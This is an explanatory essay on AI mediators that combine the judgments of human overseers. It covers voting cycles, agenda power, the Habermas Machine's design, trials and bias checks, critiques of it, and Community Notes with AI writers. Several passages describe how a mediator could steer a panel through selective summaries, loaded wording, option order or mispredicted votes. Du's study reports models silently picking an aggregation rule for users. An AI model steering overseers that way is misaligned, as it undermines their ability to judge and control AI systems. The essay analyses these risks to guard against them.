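# AI mediators that combine the judgments of many human overseers

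## How an AI mediator can shape a group's oversight decision

An AI mediator is an AI system that a group uses to reach a joint decision. It may draft texts, summarise what members wrote, moderate their discussion or combine their votes. Most AI mediators now run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can read and write prose. Developers have tried them mainly in civic settings, for example with citizens looking for common ground on a disputed policy, but they could also help people who oversee AI.

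An overseer is a person who should use their judgment to approve, correct or stop what an AI system or an institution does. Examples include a hospital board member who signs off on a diagnostic program and a regulator who can order a model off the market. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, describes human oversight as a control and safety layer within a wider system of risk management. Oversight in this sense is deliberate, and it is effective when it makes harms rarer and less severe, including any harms the human intervention itself causes. If a mediator misleads a panel of overseers, for example, the panel could stop a useful system or approve a dangerous one.

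The case for using a group of overseers, despite the higher cost, rests partly on disagreement about values, which expertise does not settle. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how the United States rewrote its rules for allocating donor kidneys. In the early 2000s, the system took account of time on the waiting list and the extra years of life a recipient could expect. Critics asked whether that was unfair to the elderly and whether it ignored medical urgency. Patients, doctors and advocates debated the rules in public consultations, and the process took 20 years to produce an algorithm that weighs ten variables.

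Knowledge is also spread across the group. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) quotes the philosopher John Rawls as saying that no legislator knows everything the others know, so discussion is a way of combining information. A security engineer, a nurse and a benefits claimant would likewise notice different failures in the same AI system.

Another issue is legitimacy, roughly whether people accept that the deciders had the right to decide. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give independent evaluators employee-like access to their systems. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) reply that evaluators cannot reassure a rival lab, let alone a rival government, when the labs engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply. They want a citizens' assembly that is independent of labs and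 governments. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that such assemblies set limits for officials before an emergency and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

A large group of overseers can write more than its members have time to read. If a thousand members each write a hundred words, the result is 100,000 words, which takes about seven hours to read. It would take the group about 7,000 hours in total for every member to read everything, and a second round would add more. Tessler and colleagues say that no human could combine even twenty opinions. That seems too pessimistic, since committee clerks do it routinely, but they are surely right about a thousand. An AI mediator removes only part of this work. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on delegating deliberation to AI representatives, points out that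 participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion moves on, so their attention still limits the process.

The mediator's work also needs checking, but people cannot reliably check a statement that merges 1,000 opinions unaided. Methods for supervising AI on work of this kind are called scalable oversight. Tessler and colleagues give the example of a reader who cannot tell whether the statement is based on opinions that the model made up.

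### Five jobs, and the power in each

A mediator can elicit views, draft options, predict votes, combine votes and report the result. Few systems do all five, and a group can delegate one job without the others. The choice of job may affect the group's decision. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) sorted 113 papers on decisions supported by language models into 17 recurring divisions of labour and tested these divisions on clinical diagnostic cases. They found that the role designers gave the model could change both its output and the decision. The cases did not involve panels of overseers, but the finding is a reason to ask which job an AI mediator has before asking whether it does that job well.

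A mediator that collects members' views can also influence which views other members see. On a large platform participants propose more ideas than anyone can respond to, so, as Grossi explains, an algorithm has to direct people's attention. It can show everyone the same ranked list, or it can send different ideas to different people, as the opinion-mapping platform Polis does. Either way, an objection that only a dozen of a thousand overseers see will not gather much support, however good it is. The mediator can also influence the decision through the wording of its questions, such as "Which safeguards would make you comfortable with release?", which presupposes a release. When the mediator coaches members one to one to help them express themselves, the rapport it builds increases the risk of manipulation, which Tessler and colleagues say needs careful monitoring.

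Whoever drafts the options for a vote has agenda power, which is influence over the decision gained by choosing the options, their wording or their order. Even with a clear ballot and an honest count, voters may find no option that represents their views. This is a concern in existing systems. The 2024 version of the Habermas Machine, which drafts many candidate statements for a group and returns a favourite, had no special mechanism to make the candidates diverse beyond preventing exact duplicates.

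Ranking 32 drafts takes more attention than most members want to give, so a model estimates how each member would rank them from what that member wrote earlier. Prediction can also make a small sample more informative. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis on using models to represent voters, reports that for samples below 30%, adding model predictions gave more accurate estimates of collective preferences than the random sample alone. But when predictions replace ballots, an overseer whom the model misreads in effect loses a vote, and may never find out. Tessler and colleagues warn that models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, and suggest showing members the predictions so that they can correct them. Prediction also raises a privacy concern. According to the thesis, a digital stand-in needs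 a great deal of personal political information to handle complex decisions, and this may open new routes to manipulation.

Combining votes is the mediator's most mechanical job if it has a fixed aggregation rule, meaning a set procedure for turning individual votes, rankings or ratings into one group result. If nobody has specified the rule, the mediator's choice of rule can change the result. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three language models the ratings that two users had assigned to five options, and concentrated on cases where two standard rules disagree. The "additive" rule picks the option with the highest total. The "least misery" rule picks the option whose lowest rating is highest, so that nobody is very unhappy. In one case, the users rated option C at 1 and 9, and option D at 4 and 4. The additive rule favors C, with a total of 10 to D's 8,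 while least misery favors D, whose lowest rating is 4 to C's 1.

When the prompt did not specify a rule, the models mostly did not mention that one had to be chosen, and they named a winner in 93% to 98% of the conflict cases. When the users said that the trade-off was theirs to make, the models nearly always set out both results and asked which one the users wanted. When the users handed the choice over, all three models picked a winner every time, but they differed in which one they picked. On real film ratings, Qwen 3.6 Plus chose the option with the highest total in 86% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 58% and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. All three applied either rule without error when told which to use, so lack of skill does not explain the difference. Rerunning an identical prompt changed the winner in 8% to 20% of cases.

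Du's pairs were either synthetic or made up of film raters who had never tried to decide anything together, so the exact percentages may not apply to a panel of overseers. The remedy, committing to a rule before the votes come in, still applies and takes little effort.

Reporting is the last step, but it may be where a mediator has the most discretion. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that automated synthesis is never neutral, because each act of compression determines which information reaches an institution. Members can't easily notice what a report leaves out, because each has seen only the ideas they wrote or responded to. In the process Grossi describes, the summary also goes back to participants to prompt further ideas, so a slant in one round's report can shape what people think to say in the next.

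### Three overseers and a cycle

Even when the voting rule is fixed and everyone votes honestly, control of the agenda can be enough to decide the outcome. Suppose three overseers must choose whether to release an AI system, restrict it to a few users, or delay it. Ana ranks the options Release, Restrict, Delay. Ben ranks them Restrict, Delay, Release. Carla ranks them Delay, Release, Restrict.

Ana and Carla prefer Release to Restrict, Ana and Ben prefer Restrict to Delay, and Ben and Carla prefer Delay to Release. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, so the group has no majority favourite, even though each person's preferences are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

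Now let a mediator schedule two votes, with the winner of the opening vote going on to face the remaining option.

| Opening vote | Held back for the final | Winner if all vote their true ranking | Winner if all look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release or Restrict | Delay | Delay | Restrict |
| Restrict or Delay | Release | Release | Delay |
| Delay or Release | Restrict | Restrict | Release |

If the overseers vote sincerely, the option that skips the opening vote always wins. Voting strategically can get an overseer a better result, but the order of the votes still determines which option wins. In the top row, Ana sees that Release would later lose to Delay, the option she likes least, so she votes for Restrict in the opening vote, and Restrict goes on to win. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the outcome if they know whether the overseers vote sincerely or strategically.

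The mediator can control the outcome just as well by deleting an option. If Delay is removed, Release wins; if Release is removed, Restrict wins; and if Restrict is removed, Delay wins. A points system doesn't help. With two points for a first place and one for a second, every option scores three, so the result depends on the tie-break.

Three people can rank three options in 216 ways, and only 12 of those produce a cycle. If Carla instead ranked Delay first, Restrict second and Release third, Restrict would beat both alternatives, and it would win in any voting order as long as everyone voted sincerely. A drafter could still prevent Restrict from winning by leaving it off the list.

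Cycles become a bigger worry as options multiply. A real release decision has several dimensions, such as the date, the number of users and the safeguards. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976, for one class of preferences, that majority voting over several dimensions usually has no stable winner, and that a suitable sequence of votes can then lead to any outcome. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) draws on a real vote. Plott and Levine's flying club had to choose its fleet of aircraft at a single meeting, by majority vote, from a few hundred remaining possibilities. They had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that within some range of circumstances it appears possible to control a group's decision through the agenda alone, but they could not yet say where that range ends.

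An AI mediator can influence a group's decision without intending to, for example by listing the options in the order it generated them. A panel can protect itself by collecting full rankings and publishing every head-to-head result, which at least exposes any cycle in the group's preferences. It then needs a tie-break rule agreed in advance, and even "delay when in doubt" is a value judgment that people have to make.

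### Bias, steering and persuasion

Mediator bias and steering are two different problems. Mediator bias is a systematic difference between members' input and what the mediator reports or proposes, whatever the cause. Steering is a change the mediator causes in the group's decision, whether intended or not.

Bias and steering can occur separately. A mediator that regularly softens objections in its summaries is biased, but if 900 of 1,000 overseers want a delay, the delay will probably go through anyway. A mediator could also report every overseer's rankings accurately and still steer the decision by choosing which options they vote on first. An auditor can find bias by comparing the members' input with the mediator's output, but finding steering requires estimating what the same group would have decided with another mediator or with none.

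Persuasion by good arguments is neither of these. Suppose Ben points out that the safety tests skipped the languages most users speak, the mediator passes this on, and Ana moves from Release to Delay. The mediator played a part in changing the decision, but any faithful mediator would have passed on the same point. Ana can check the claim and answer it, and she would presumably stand by her new view after learning how the argument reached her.

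A mediator that selects which arguments to pass on can steer a group without saying anything false. For example, it could forward five sound reasons for release and withhold five sound reasons for delay. The selection therefore has to be even-handed and open to inspection, and each argument has to be sound. Tessler and colleagues similarly say that the AI should support discussion, not force opinions into one perspective or manipulate participants into agreement. This standard is hard to enforce because persuasion and manipulation both bring a group closer to agreement.

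### Has a panel overseeing AI used one?

Most evidence on AI mediators comes from civic deliberation and fact-checking. There is no known case of a panel with the power to approve, correct or stop an AI system using one to reach its decision. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reports a similar case in which AI tools sorted input from over 100,000 respondents into themes for the UK government's 2023 AI Safety Summit and so contributed to the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's joint statement. That account is unconfirmed, and even if it is accurate, the respondents were commenting rather than ruling on any AI system. Public panels that write rules for AI models are a closer match, but they set rules in advance rather than judge a particular release. The assembly that Landemore and Tang advocate is still a proposal.

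The mathematics of voting cycles and aggregation rules applies to any group that votes, but findings from the civic cases about how people behave are less likely to carry over to oversight. Tessler and colleagues ask whether participants would still deliberate in good faith if the political stakes were real, and they note that the Habermas Machine assumes sincere input. An overseer whose money or career depends on a release has a reason to misstate their preferences.

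An AI company has little to gain from either answer when its model helps citizens discuss the voting age, but it has a stake in the outcome when they discuss how to oversee AI. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* proposes using the AI companies' best models to ask the public what AI should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. The infrastructure for that exists, as the article says, but the companies would be running interviews about how their own products should be governed.

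## The Habermas Machine, which drafts one statement for a whole group

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in October 2024, reports experiments with the system. It was trained to write group statements, which are texts that a mediator offers as the shared position of a group. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher whose theory of democracy centres on public argument between free and equal citizens. The machine drafts candidate statements, predicts how each member would vote on them and combines the predicted votes. Members still write their own opinions and choose the final text.

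The participants discussed British political questions, such as whether to privatise the National Health Service. Both of the machine's language models are versions of Chinchilla, which DeepMind built in 2022, so the results show what models that are weak by today's standards could do in 2024. The machine's design and the doubts about it are less dated than the models.

### One round, from opinions to a revised statement

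A group of up to five people gets a yes-or-no question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A round takes about fifteen minutes.

1. Each member says how far they agree with the proposal and writes a short opinion in private. Members never talk to each other.
2. The machine reads the opinions and returns four group statements.
3. The members rank the four, and a fixed voting rule picks a winner.
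4. Each member writes a critique of the winner.
5. The machine drafts revised statements from the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner. The members rank these too.
6. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one, then give their own position on the question again.

Most of the machine's processing happens in step 2. According to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the article's supplement, a generative model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) writes 16 candidate statements. A much smaller model with 1.4 billion parameters, called the personalised reward model, then takes the question, one member's opinion and one candidate, and outputs a score predicting how much that member would like the candidate. For five members and 16 candidates, it produces 80 scores. The machine turns each member's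 scores into a ranking, holds a simulated election and keeps the winner. It runs this process four times, so the members see four statements chosen from 64 candidates.

The reward model learned from real rankings. Participants ranked four statements at a time, and the team split each ranking into pairs of a preferred and a less preferred statement. They then fitted a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that member $i$ prefers statement $s$ to statement $t$ depends on the gap between the two scores:

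$$P_i(s \text{ over } t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i(s) - r_i(t))}}$$

Here $r_i(s)$ is the score of statement $s$ for member $i$. If two statements have equal scores, the member is equally likely to prefer either one. If $s$ scores 1 point higher than the other statement, the member has a 73% chance of preferring $s$, and a 2-point lead raises this to 88%. Adding the same amount to all of one member's scores changes none of these probabilities, so the scores can show that Ana prefers one statement to another, but not that she cares about it more than Ben does.

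Over three rounds, the team retrained the generative model on its own statements that participants had rated above 5 out of 7 for quality. The system also simulates an election by predicting how people would vote. When the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that this election did more than the retraining or any other part to produce statements that groups endorsed, as Tessler and colleagues explain in their 2026 follow-up.

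The team also tested how well Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger Google model of the time, could predict the rankings without special training. It did better than chance but significantly worse than the small reward model. Today's models might well close that gap, so a panel choosing a predictor now would have to repeat the comparison.

### How the machine counts predicted votes

DeepMind's earlier version counted differently. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, also trained a model to draft statements and another to predict each person's agreement, but they combined the predicted scores directly. They used a family of formulas from welfare economics:

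$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

In this formula $u_i$ is the predicted agreement of person $i$, $n$ is the size of the group, and $\alpha$ sets how much inequality counts against a statement. At $\alpha = 0$ the result is the plain average, which picks the same winner as the additive rule in Du's experiment. As $\alpha$ grows, the result approaches the lowest score in the group, which is the least misery rule. (At $\alpha = 1$, where the exponent is undefined, a geometric mean takes over.)

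Bakker and colleagues tried different settings of the aggregation rule on real groups and found no reliable difference in either the average agreement or the agreement of the strongest dissenter. One possible reason is that 16 drafts written by the same model from the same few opinions are so alike that most rules pick a similar one. If so, a panel that debates its aggregation rule but leaves the drafting to the model may be focusing on the less important choice.

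Another weakness of combining scores is that it treats one person's strength of feeling as comparable with another's, so a member could gain influence by exaggerating. The 2024 machine uses only rankings, which it combines using a rule that the voting theorist Markus Schulze proposed in 1997.

The Schulze method first counts, for every pair of drafts, how many members rank each one above the other. A draft that beats all the others head to head wins. If the majorities run in a circle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, the method compares chains of victories in which each draft beats the next. A chain is as strong as its narrowest victory, and one draft places above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than any chain back.

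Suppose nine members rank three drafts. Four rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. C's direct win over A has a strength of 5. A also has a chain of wins to C through B, with a strength of 6, the smaller of its two winning totals, so A places above C. A's direct win over B has a strength of 7, while B's chain to A through C has a strength of only 5, so A places above B too and wins. In effect, the method overrides the narrowest majority in the cycle. It could not have settled the three overseers' dispute over a release, because all the majorities in their cycle were the same size.

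The team chose the method partly for its independence of clones. Clones are options that every voter ranks next to each other. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding copies of an option neither helps nor harms that option against the rest. Many familiar rules lack this property. In the table below, three of five members prefer draft A to draft B, and the other two prefer B.

| Drafts on the ballot | Winner by most first places | Winner by points | Winner by the Schulze method |
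|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | A |
| Three versions of A, one of B | B | A version of A | A version of A |
| One version of A, two of B | A | A version of B | A |

In the middle row, A's three supporters each have a different favourite version, so B wins with two first places. In the bottom row, a first place earns two points and a second place one. Everyone slightly prefers the same version of B to the others, so A's supporters each give it one point and it beats A by 7 points to 6. No member changes their mind about A and B in either row. Under the Schulze method, A still beats every version of B by three votes to two.

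This matters more when a language model writes the candidates. Human groups seldom put the same proposal on the ballot several times, but a model that answers one prompt 16 times will produce many paraphrases. The idea it repeats most may depend on its training data or on the order in which it reads the opinions. (Bakker and colleagues shuffled that order for every draft.) Under a points system, this repetition could change the result without anyone intending it.

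The Schulze method's protection against near-duplicate drafts is incomplete. Two paraphrases count as clones only if no predicted ranking places another draft between them, and an imperfect reward model will sometimes place one there. The method also can't elect a draft that was never written, so the drafting model still controls which statements it can choose from.

### The trials with human mediators and a citizens' assembly

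The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In the most widely quoted one, Tessler and colleagues compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators who saw the same opinions. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. They also rated the machine's statements as more informative, clearer and less biased. *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, a summary for health communicators from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, adds that the machine's statements presented the majority position better but did not differ significantly from the human ones in how they included the minority's.

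The human mediators had an incentive to write statements the group would like, but they were amateurs drawn from the same pool as the other participants. Their only task was to turn a few paragraphs into one, which suits a language model. A trained mediator would normally also ask questions, notice who has gone quiet and try out a compromise before writing it down. The machine's twelve-point lead over amateurs at drafting is a real result, but it isn't evidence about professional mediation. The paper puts more weight on speed and scale, since the machine needed seconds and the human mediators needed minutes.

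Agreement between group members' own opinions rose by about eight points after the machine mediated, but not when people only read each other's opinions. According to the LessWrong explainer, human mediators produced about the same increase, so the effect was not specific to AI.

It is hard to say what changed their opinions. The members who had a mediator ranked drafts, wrote critiques and saw a text presented as the group's common position, and any of these could bring opinions together. Writing a critique makes people think, and a good draft may contain an argument that none of them had connected with their own view. People may also drift toward whatever they believe their group thinks. The comparison with readers can't separate these causes. A panel of overseers would need to know whether Carla dropped her objection because of a better argument or because a fluent paragraph made her feel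 outnumbered.

The experiments also didn't include a group whose members simply talked to each other. They show that reading a mediator's statement brings people closer to agreement than reading each other's opinions does, but they don't show whether it works better than a conversation.

The team then repeated the exercise in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, selected with the help of the Sortition Foundation to match the demographics of the UK. The main findings held up. On certain topics, separate groups also moved in the same direction. This could have happened because the same good arguments came up in each group, or because the machine leaned the same way every time. The assembly used only one AI mediator, so there was nothing to compare it with.

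The 2022 experiments better show how often such a system succeeds on hard questions. Group members started out on different sides of about half of the questions, and in 41% of those cases, at least one of the model's statements won at least mild agreement from everyone. Participants also preferred the model's best statement to the best opinion by another member 65% of the time, although the people who wrote those opinions were not trying to find a compromise.

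### Three checks for bias

The most convincing check is an experiment in the 2022 study. Bakker and colleagues silently left one or two members' opinions out of the input for some of the statements, then asked everyone to rate the results. Members whose opinions were left out agreed less, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but rated the writing quality about the same as the others did. The model was therefore using what people wrote, not just producing prose that anyone would agree with.

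A difference of half a point on a seven-point scale is clear across hundreds of people, but a single member could hardly notice it. Someone whose opinion never reached the model would see a well-written statement that they agreed with slightly less than usual, and would have little reason to suspect that their opinion had been left out.

For the 2024 machine, the team measured where each statement stood between the two sides. They used text embeddings, which turn a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. In that space they found the direction that separates, for example, "Voting should be compulsory" from "Voting should not be compulsory". They then estimated the weight of the minority's opinions in the group statements, which was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the critiques.

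In a full group of five, a minority makes up 0.2 or 0.4 of the members, so 0.29 is in the range that equal treatment would produce. Tessler and colleagues likewise concluded in 2026 that the first statements weighted both sides in proportion to their size, and that the machine over-weighted minorities after the critiques, probably because people who dislike a statement have more to say about it. Many panels would welcome the extra weight, since a safety objection often starts with one person. But it was a result of the procedure that nobody chose, and with other questions or another model the machine could have under-weighted minorities instead.

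The measure also records only how far a statement leans toward yes or no, not which reasons it gives or whether it adds something new. According to the LessWrong explainer, in one session on compulsory voting the machine wrote that the government should encourage turnout by non-coercive means, which no participant had suggested. The group liked the statement, and four of the five ended up against fining non-voters. An inventive human mediator might have done the same. Still, the machine had added its own policy to a text presented as the group's view, and a measure of yes and no would register the statement as an ordinary compromise.

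The third check was the most direct test of steering. Some statements leaned further to one side than others, so the team tested whether members' opinions shifted with the slant. The estimated link was b = 0.11, with p = 0.15. If there were no link, chance would produce one at least this strong about 15% of the time. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the result was not statistically significant.

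This is weak evidence that the machine didn't steer anyone. If the test was two-sided, these two numbers imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.26. The data are compatible with no effect, and also with an effect more than twice as large as the estimate. If the true link were 0.11, a study with this much noise would find it significant only about three times in ten. To show that steering is negligible, the team would have had to say in advance how large an effect would worry them and then rule out anything larger.

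Even a precise estimate of zero would not rule out every kind of bias. The check compares more slanted statements with less slanted ones, so it can't detect a lean that all the statements share. It measures only whether statements lean for or against, so it would miss a machine that shifted a group's attention from one set of reasons to another. The team also trained this machine to find agreement, so the result is no evidence about a mediator whose owner wants a particular answer.

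### Where unfairness can enter

The reward model, the candidates and the aggregation rule can each be unfair while the other two work perfectly.

Suppose three of five members prefer draft A and two prefer draft B. If the reward model wrongly predicts that one of A's supporters prefers B, B wins the simulated election three to two, and the members may never get to vote on A. Random mistakes would even out over many decisions, but repeated mistakes about the same kind of person would not. The training data make repeated mistakes likely, because the 2,110 people whose rankings trained the machine all lived in the UK and came from a crowdsourcing site, and too few were over 65.

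In 2022, Bakker and colleagues had participants rate every statement twice, and discarded the training data of a third of them because their two ratings differed too much. Many were probably clicking at random. But undecided people also change their answers, and a model that never learns from them may predict them badly when it serves a real panel, which can't discard a third of its members.

Tessler and colleagues suggest some fixes. The system could give uncertain guesses about members' views less weight in the vote count than confident ones. It could use counting rules whose results a few errors can't overturn. Or it could ask a member a further question when its guess about their view is uncertain. The last seems the most useful for a small panel, since it replaces a guess with an answer and takes one person a minute.

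Tessler and colleagues propose that the candidate statements, taken together, should match the spread of opinion in the group so that no members go unrepresented, even if individual statements lean to one side. They concede that this is hard to measure, because a good common-ground statement often reframes the question and so resembles none of the original opinions. A group could also ask for several statements instead of one, which would change the problem considerably.

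The aggregation rule can be unfair even when the guesses are right and the drafts are varied. Under the Schulze method, if three members of a five-person group share a favourite draft, that draft beats every other by at least three to two, so it wins however the other two members rank the drafts. Minorities in the experiments did better than this mainly because the model tended to draft compromises and because the critiques gave them another chance to influence the statement, not because the voting rule protected them.

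### Does it count as deliberation?

Critics have gone after both the trust that participants placed in the machine and the idea of deliberation behind it.

In a May 2025 letter to *Science*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that perceived objectivity may have influenced how participants judged the machine's work, according to the summary in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*. They suggest that people may trust the machine because they misunderstand its designers' choices, such as how to rank the statements or tune the models, and they call for research on how this affects outcomes. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that participants who take a statement to be neutral may examine it less critically.

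If they are right, people rated the machine's statements as "less biased" partly because they see machines in general as less biased. The experiments would then overstate the quality of the text, and people's trust in machines would itself become a way to steer them. Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing people identical statements under a human or an AI label.

Tessler and colleagues did not mention this letter in their 2026 paper, and they worry more about the opposite problem, that people often reject algorithms even when the algorithms do better than humans. They want to build trust by explaining how the machine works and letting members see and correct its predictions. Those measures could help with both problems, because a member who finds that the machine has misread them will rightly trust it less. Reassuring members that the system is fair would help only with aversion,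 and would make Cohen and Kugelberg's problem worse.

Sætra's larger objection is that people who sit alone and exchange text with a machine are not deliberating. He sees deliberation as a social process in which friction between people builds respect and understanding, and the team measured agreement and endorsement without asking whether participants came to respect or trust each other. The 2026 paper cites Sætra and grants part of this objection. It argues that private input has its own advantages, since people may be more candid when nobody is watching, and that whether a proposal needs personal trust behind it to be good or to last is an open empirical question. It also cites surveys in which participants mostly felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure.

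The surveys rebut the charge that the process felt alienating, but they can't show whether participants were steered, because people who have been steered skilfully don't feel pushed. The argument about candour is stronger for overseers than for citizens, since a junior engineer who doubts that a system is safe may well write what they would not say in front of their manager. But members who never meet can't question each other, which a panel needs to do when it has to examine technical claims.

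Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, goes further and objects to the machine's goal. The designers took from Habermas the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Palomo Hernández calls this a misreading. In Habermas's account, participants must be open to agreement but need not reach it, and any result stays open to challenge. But the machine always ends with a statement and cannot report that two positions are irreconcilable.

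Palomo Hernández also objects that members act at only four points, twice to write and twice to evaluate, and that they had no say over the agenda. A language model generated the questions from examples the designers had written, and the designers removed questions they thought likely to provoke extreme or offensive replies. He admits that the lack of say over the agenda is a fault of the experiments more than of the machine, since a group could bring its own question. His charge that the machine follows a utilitarian logic and maximises average agreement fits the 2022 version but not the 2024 one, which counts votes by comparing rankings.

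One of his arguments is that a favorable demonstration of AI in public life helps Google, the sponsor, because people who see less risk in AI ask for less regulation. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to run the next trial, especially if the subject is AI, though it doesn't mean the data are wrong.

The 2026 paper does not name Palomo Hernández either, but it softens the goal by letting "common ground" include a statement that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another. Such a statement would give a later meeting its agenda. The paper also describes the machine's texts as proposals for people to revise, approve or reject, and says that the machine should not produce binding policies on its own.

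This answers much of the objection in principle. In practice, the 2024 machine learned to produce statements that people rank highly, and it is unclear whether people rank a blunt list of disagreements above a smooth compromise. Tessler and colleagues warn that optimising for endorsement in large groups could lead to short, bland statements. For a panel that has to approve or stop an AI system, the list of disagreements would usually be more useful, because a statement like "We support release with appropriate safeguards" could win votes from five people who each have different safeguards in mind.

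### What came next

The team itself ran the main replication so far, in the 200-person assembly. It released its questions and data, so outsiders can attempt another. The team now thinks that a group could build a similar machine from ordinary chatbots with suitable prompts, which would remove most of the cost of training. That version would lack the reward model that had learned from real rankings, so its builders would need to check again how well the system predicts people.

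In 2026 Tessler and colleagues still listed security, the privacy of people's opinions and who should train and run the system as open problems for its use outside the laboratory. They had tested it only with groups of up to five people, but had ideas for handling groups of a thousand by merging statements from many small groups. Criticism has also widened beyond the machine itself. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) discusses it together with citizens' assemblies and the European Union.

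In 2025 Bakker and three other researchers applied a similar idea to fact-checking with Supernotes, a system that drafts notes for misleading posts on the social network X. Fact-checking is a harder test in one respect, because a note about a false claim has to be true as well as acceptable to the group, while a statement about the voting age only has to be acceptable.

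## Community Notes with AI writers and human raters

Supernotes builds on Community Notes, X's system for letting users add corrections and context to misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes with links to their sources, other volunteers rate the notes, and a fixed algorithm uses the ratings to select which notes everyone sees. X started a pilot in January 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced their own versions. People wrote all the notes on X until September 2025, when it began allowing AI writers, which are programs that pick a post, research it and propose a note. X labels these notes as AI-generated, and people still do all the rating.

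The raters are overseers in a narrow sense, because X publishes an AI writer's note only if they approve it. Their ratings also limit how many notes each AI writer may submit. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the quota system they run for X in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A writer with a good record can submit up to 500 notes a day, but if raters reject eight of its last ten decided notes, its limit drops to two. Still, a note under a post matters much less than the release of an AI system, and the raters are volunteers who choose when to rate, rather than a panel with a duty to decide.

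### How the algorithm counts ratings

A rater marks a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the algorithm, a model that predicts the rating $r_{un}$ that user $u$ gives to note $n$:

$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

- $\mu$ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
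- $i_u$ is how much more generous user $u$ is than other raters.
- $f_u$ is the user's viewpoint and $f_n$ is the note's viewpoint. Their product raises the predicted rating when both have the same sign and lowers it when the signs differ.
- $i_n$ is the approval that remains after the other terms have explained what they can. The algorithm treats it as the note's helpfulness score.

The algorithm infers all these numbers by finding the values that best fit the ratings. It has no data on anyone's politics, but on X the viewpoint number follows the left–right divide fairly closely.

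In simplified form, X shows a note if $i_n$ is at least 0.4 and $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5. The real rule adds further checks, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.2 and every rater is equally generous, so $i_u$ is 0. Suppose also that 80% of raters have a viewpoint of +1 and the other 20% have −1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score $i_n$ | 0.5 | 0.2 |
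| Note's viewpoint $f_n$ | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Predicted rating from the 80% | 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.0 |
| Predicted rating from the 20% | 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.2 |
| Average over all raters | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Does X show it? | Yes | No |

(Nobody can give a rating of −0.2, but the model's predictions aren't limited to the rating scale.) A rule that looked only at average approval could not separate these two notes. The algorithm attributes most of Note B's popularity to the majority's liking for its viewpoint, and Note B fails both tests. If the two camps swapped sizes, Note A's average would fall only to 0.64, while Note B's would fall to 0.04. Bridging means favouring items that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

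The formula has no term for truth, so a false note that pleased both camps would score higher than an accurate note that one camp resented.

The rule also demands a minimum number of ratings, though not openly. When the algorithm fits the model, it applies a penalty that pulls each term toward zero, and the penalty on $i_n$ is five times as heavy as the one on the viewpoint terms. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, works out that every note in effect starts with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. If a note has $k$ real ratings, and they exceed what the other terms predict by an average of $\bar{r}$, its score is

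$$i_n = \bar{r} \cdot \frac{k}{k + 8.97}$$

If the raters from the example rate a note that leans neither way, each "helpful" rating is 0.8 above expectation. Eight "helpful" ratings and no others give the note a score of 0.38, which is too low, while ten give it 0.42, which is enough. This fits Miller and colleagues' observation that, in practice, a note generally needs at least ten ratings before X shows it.

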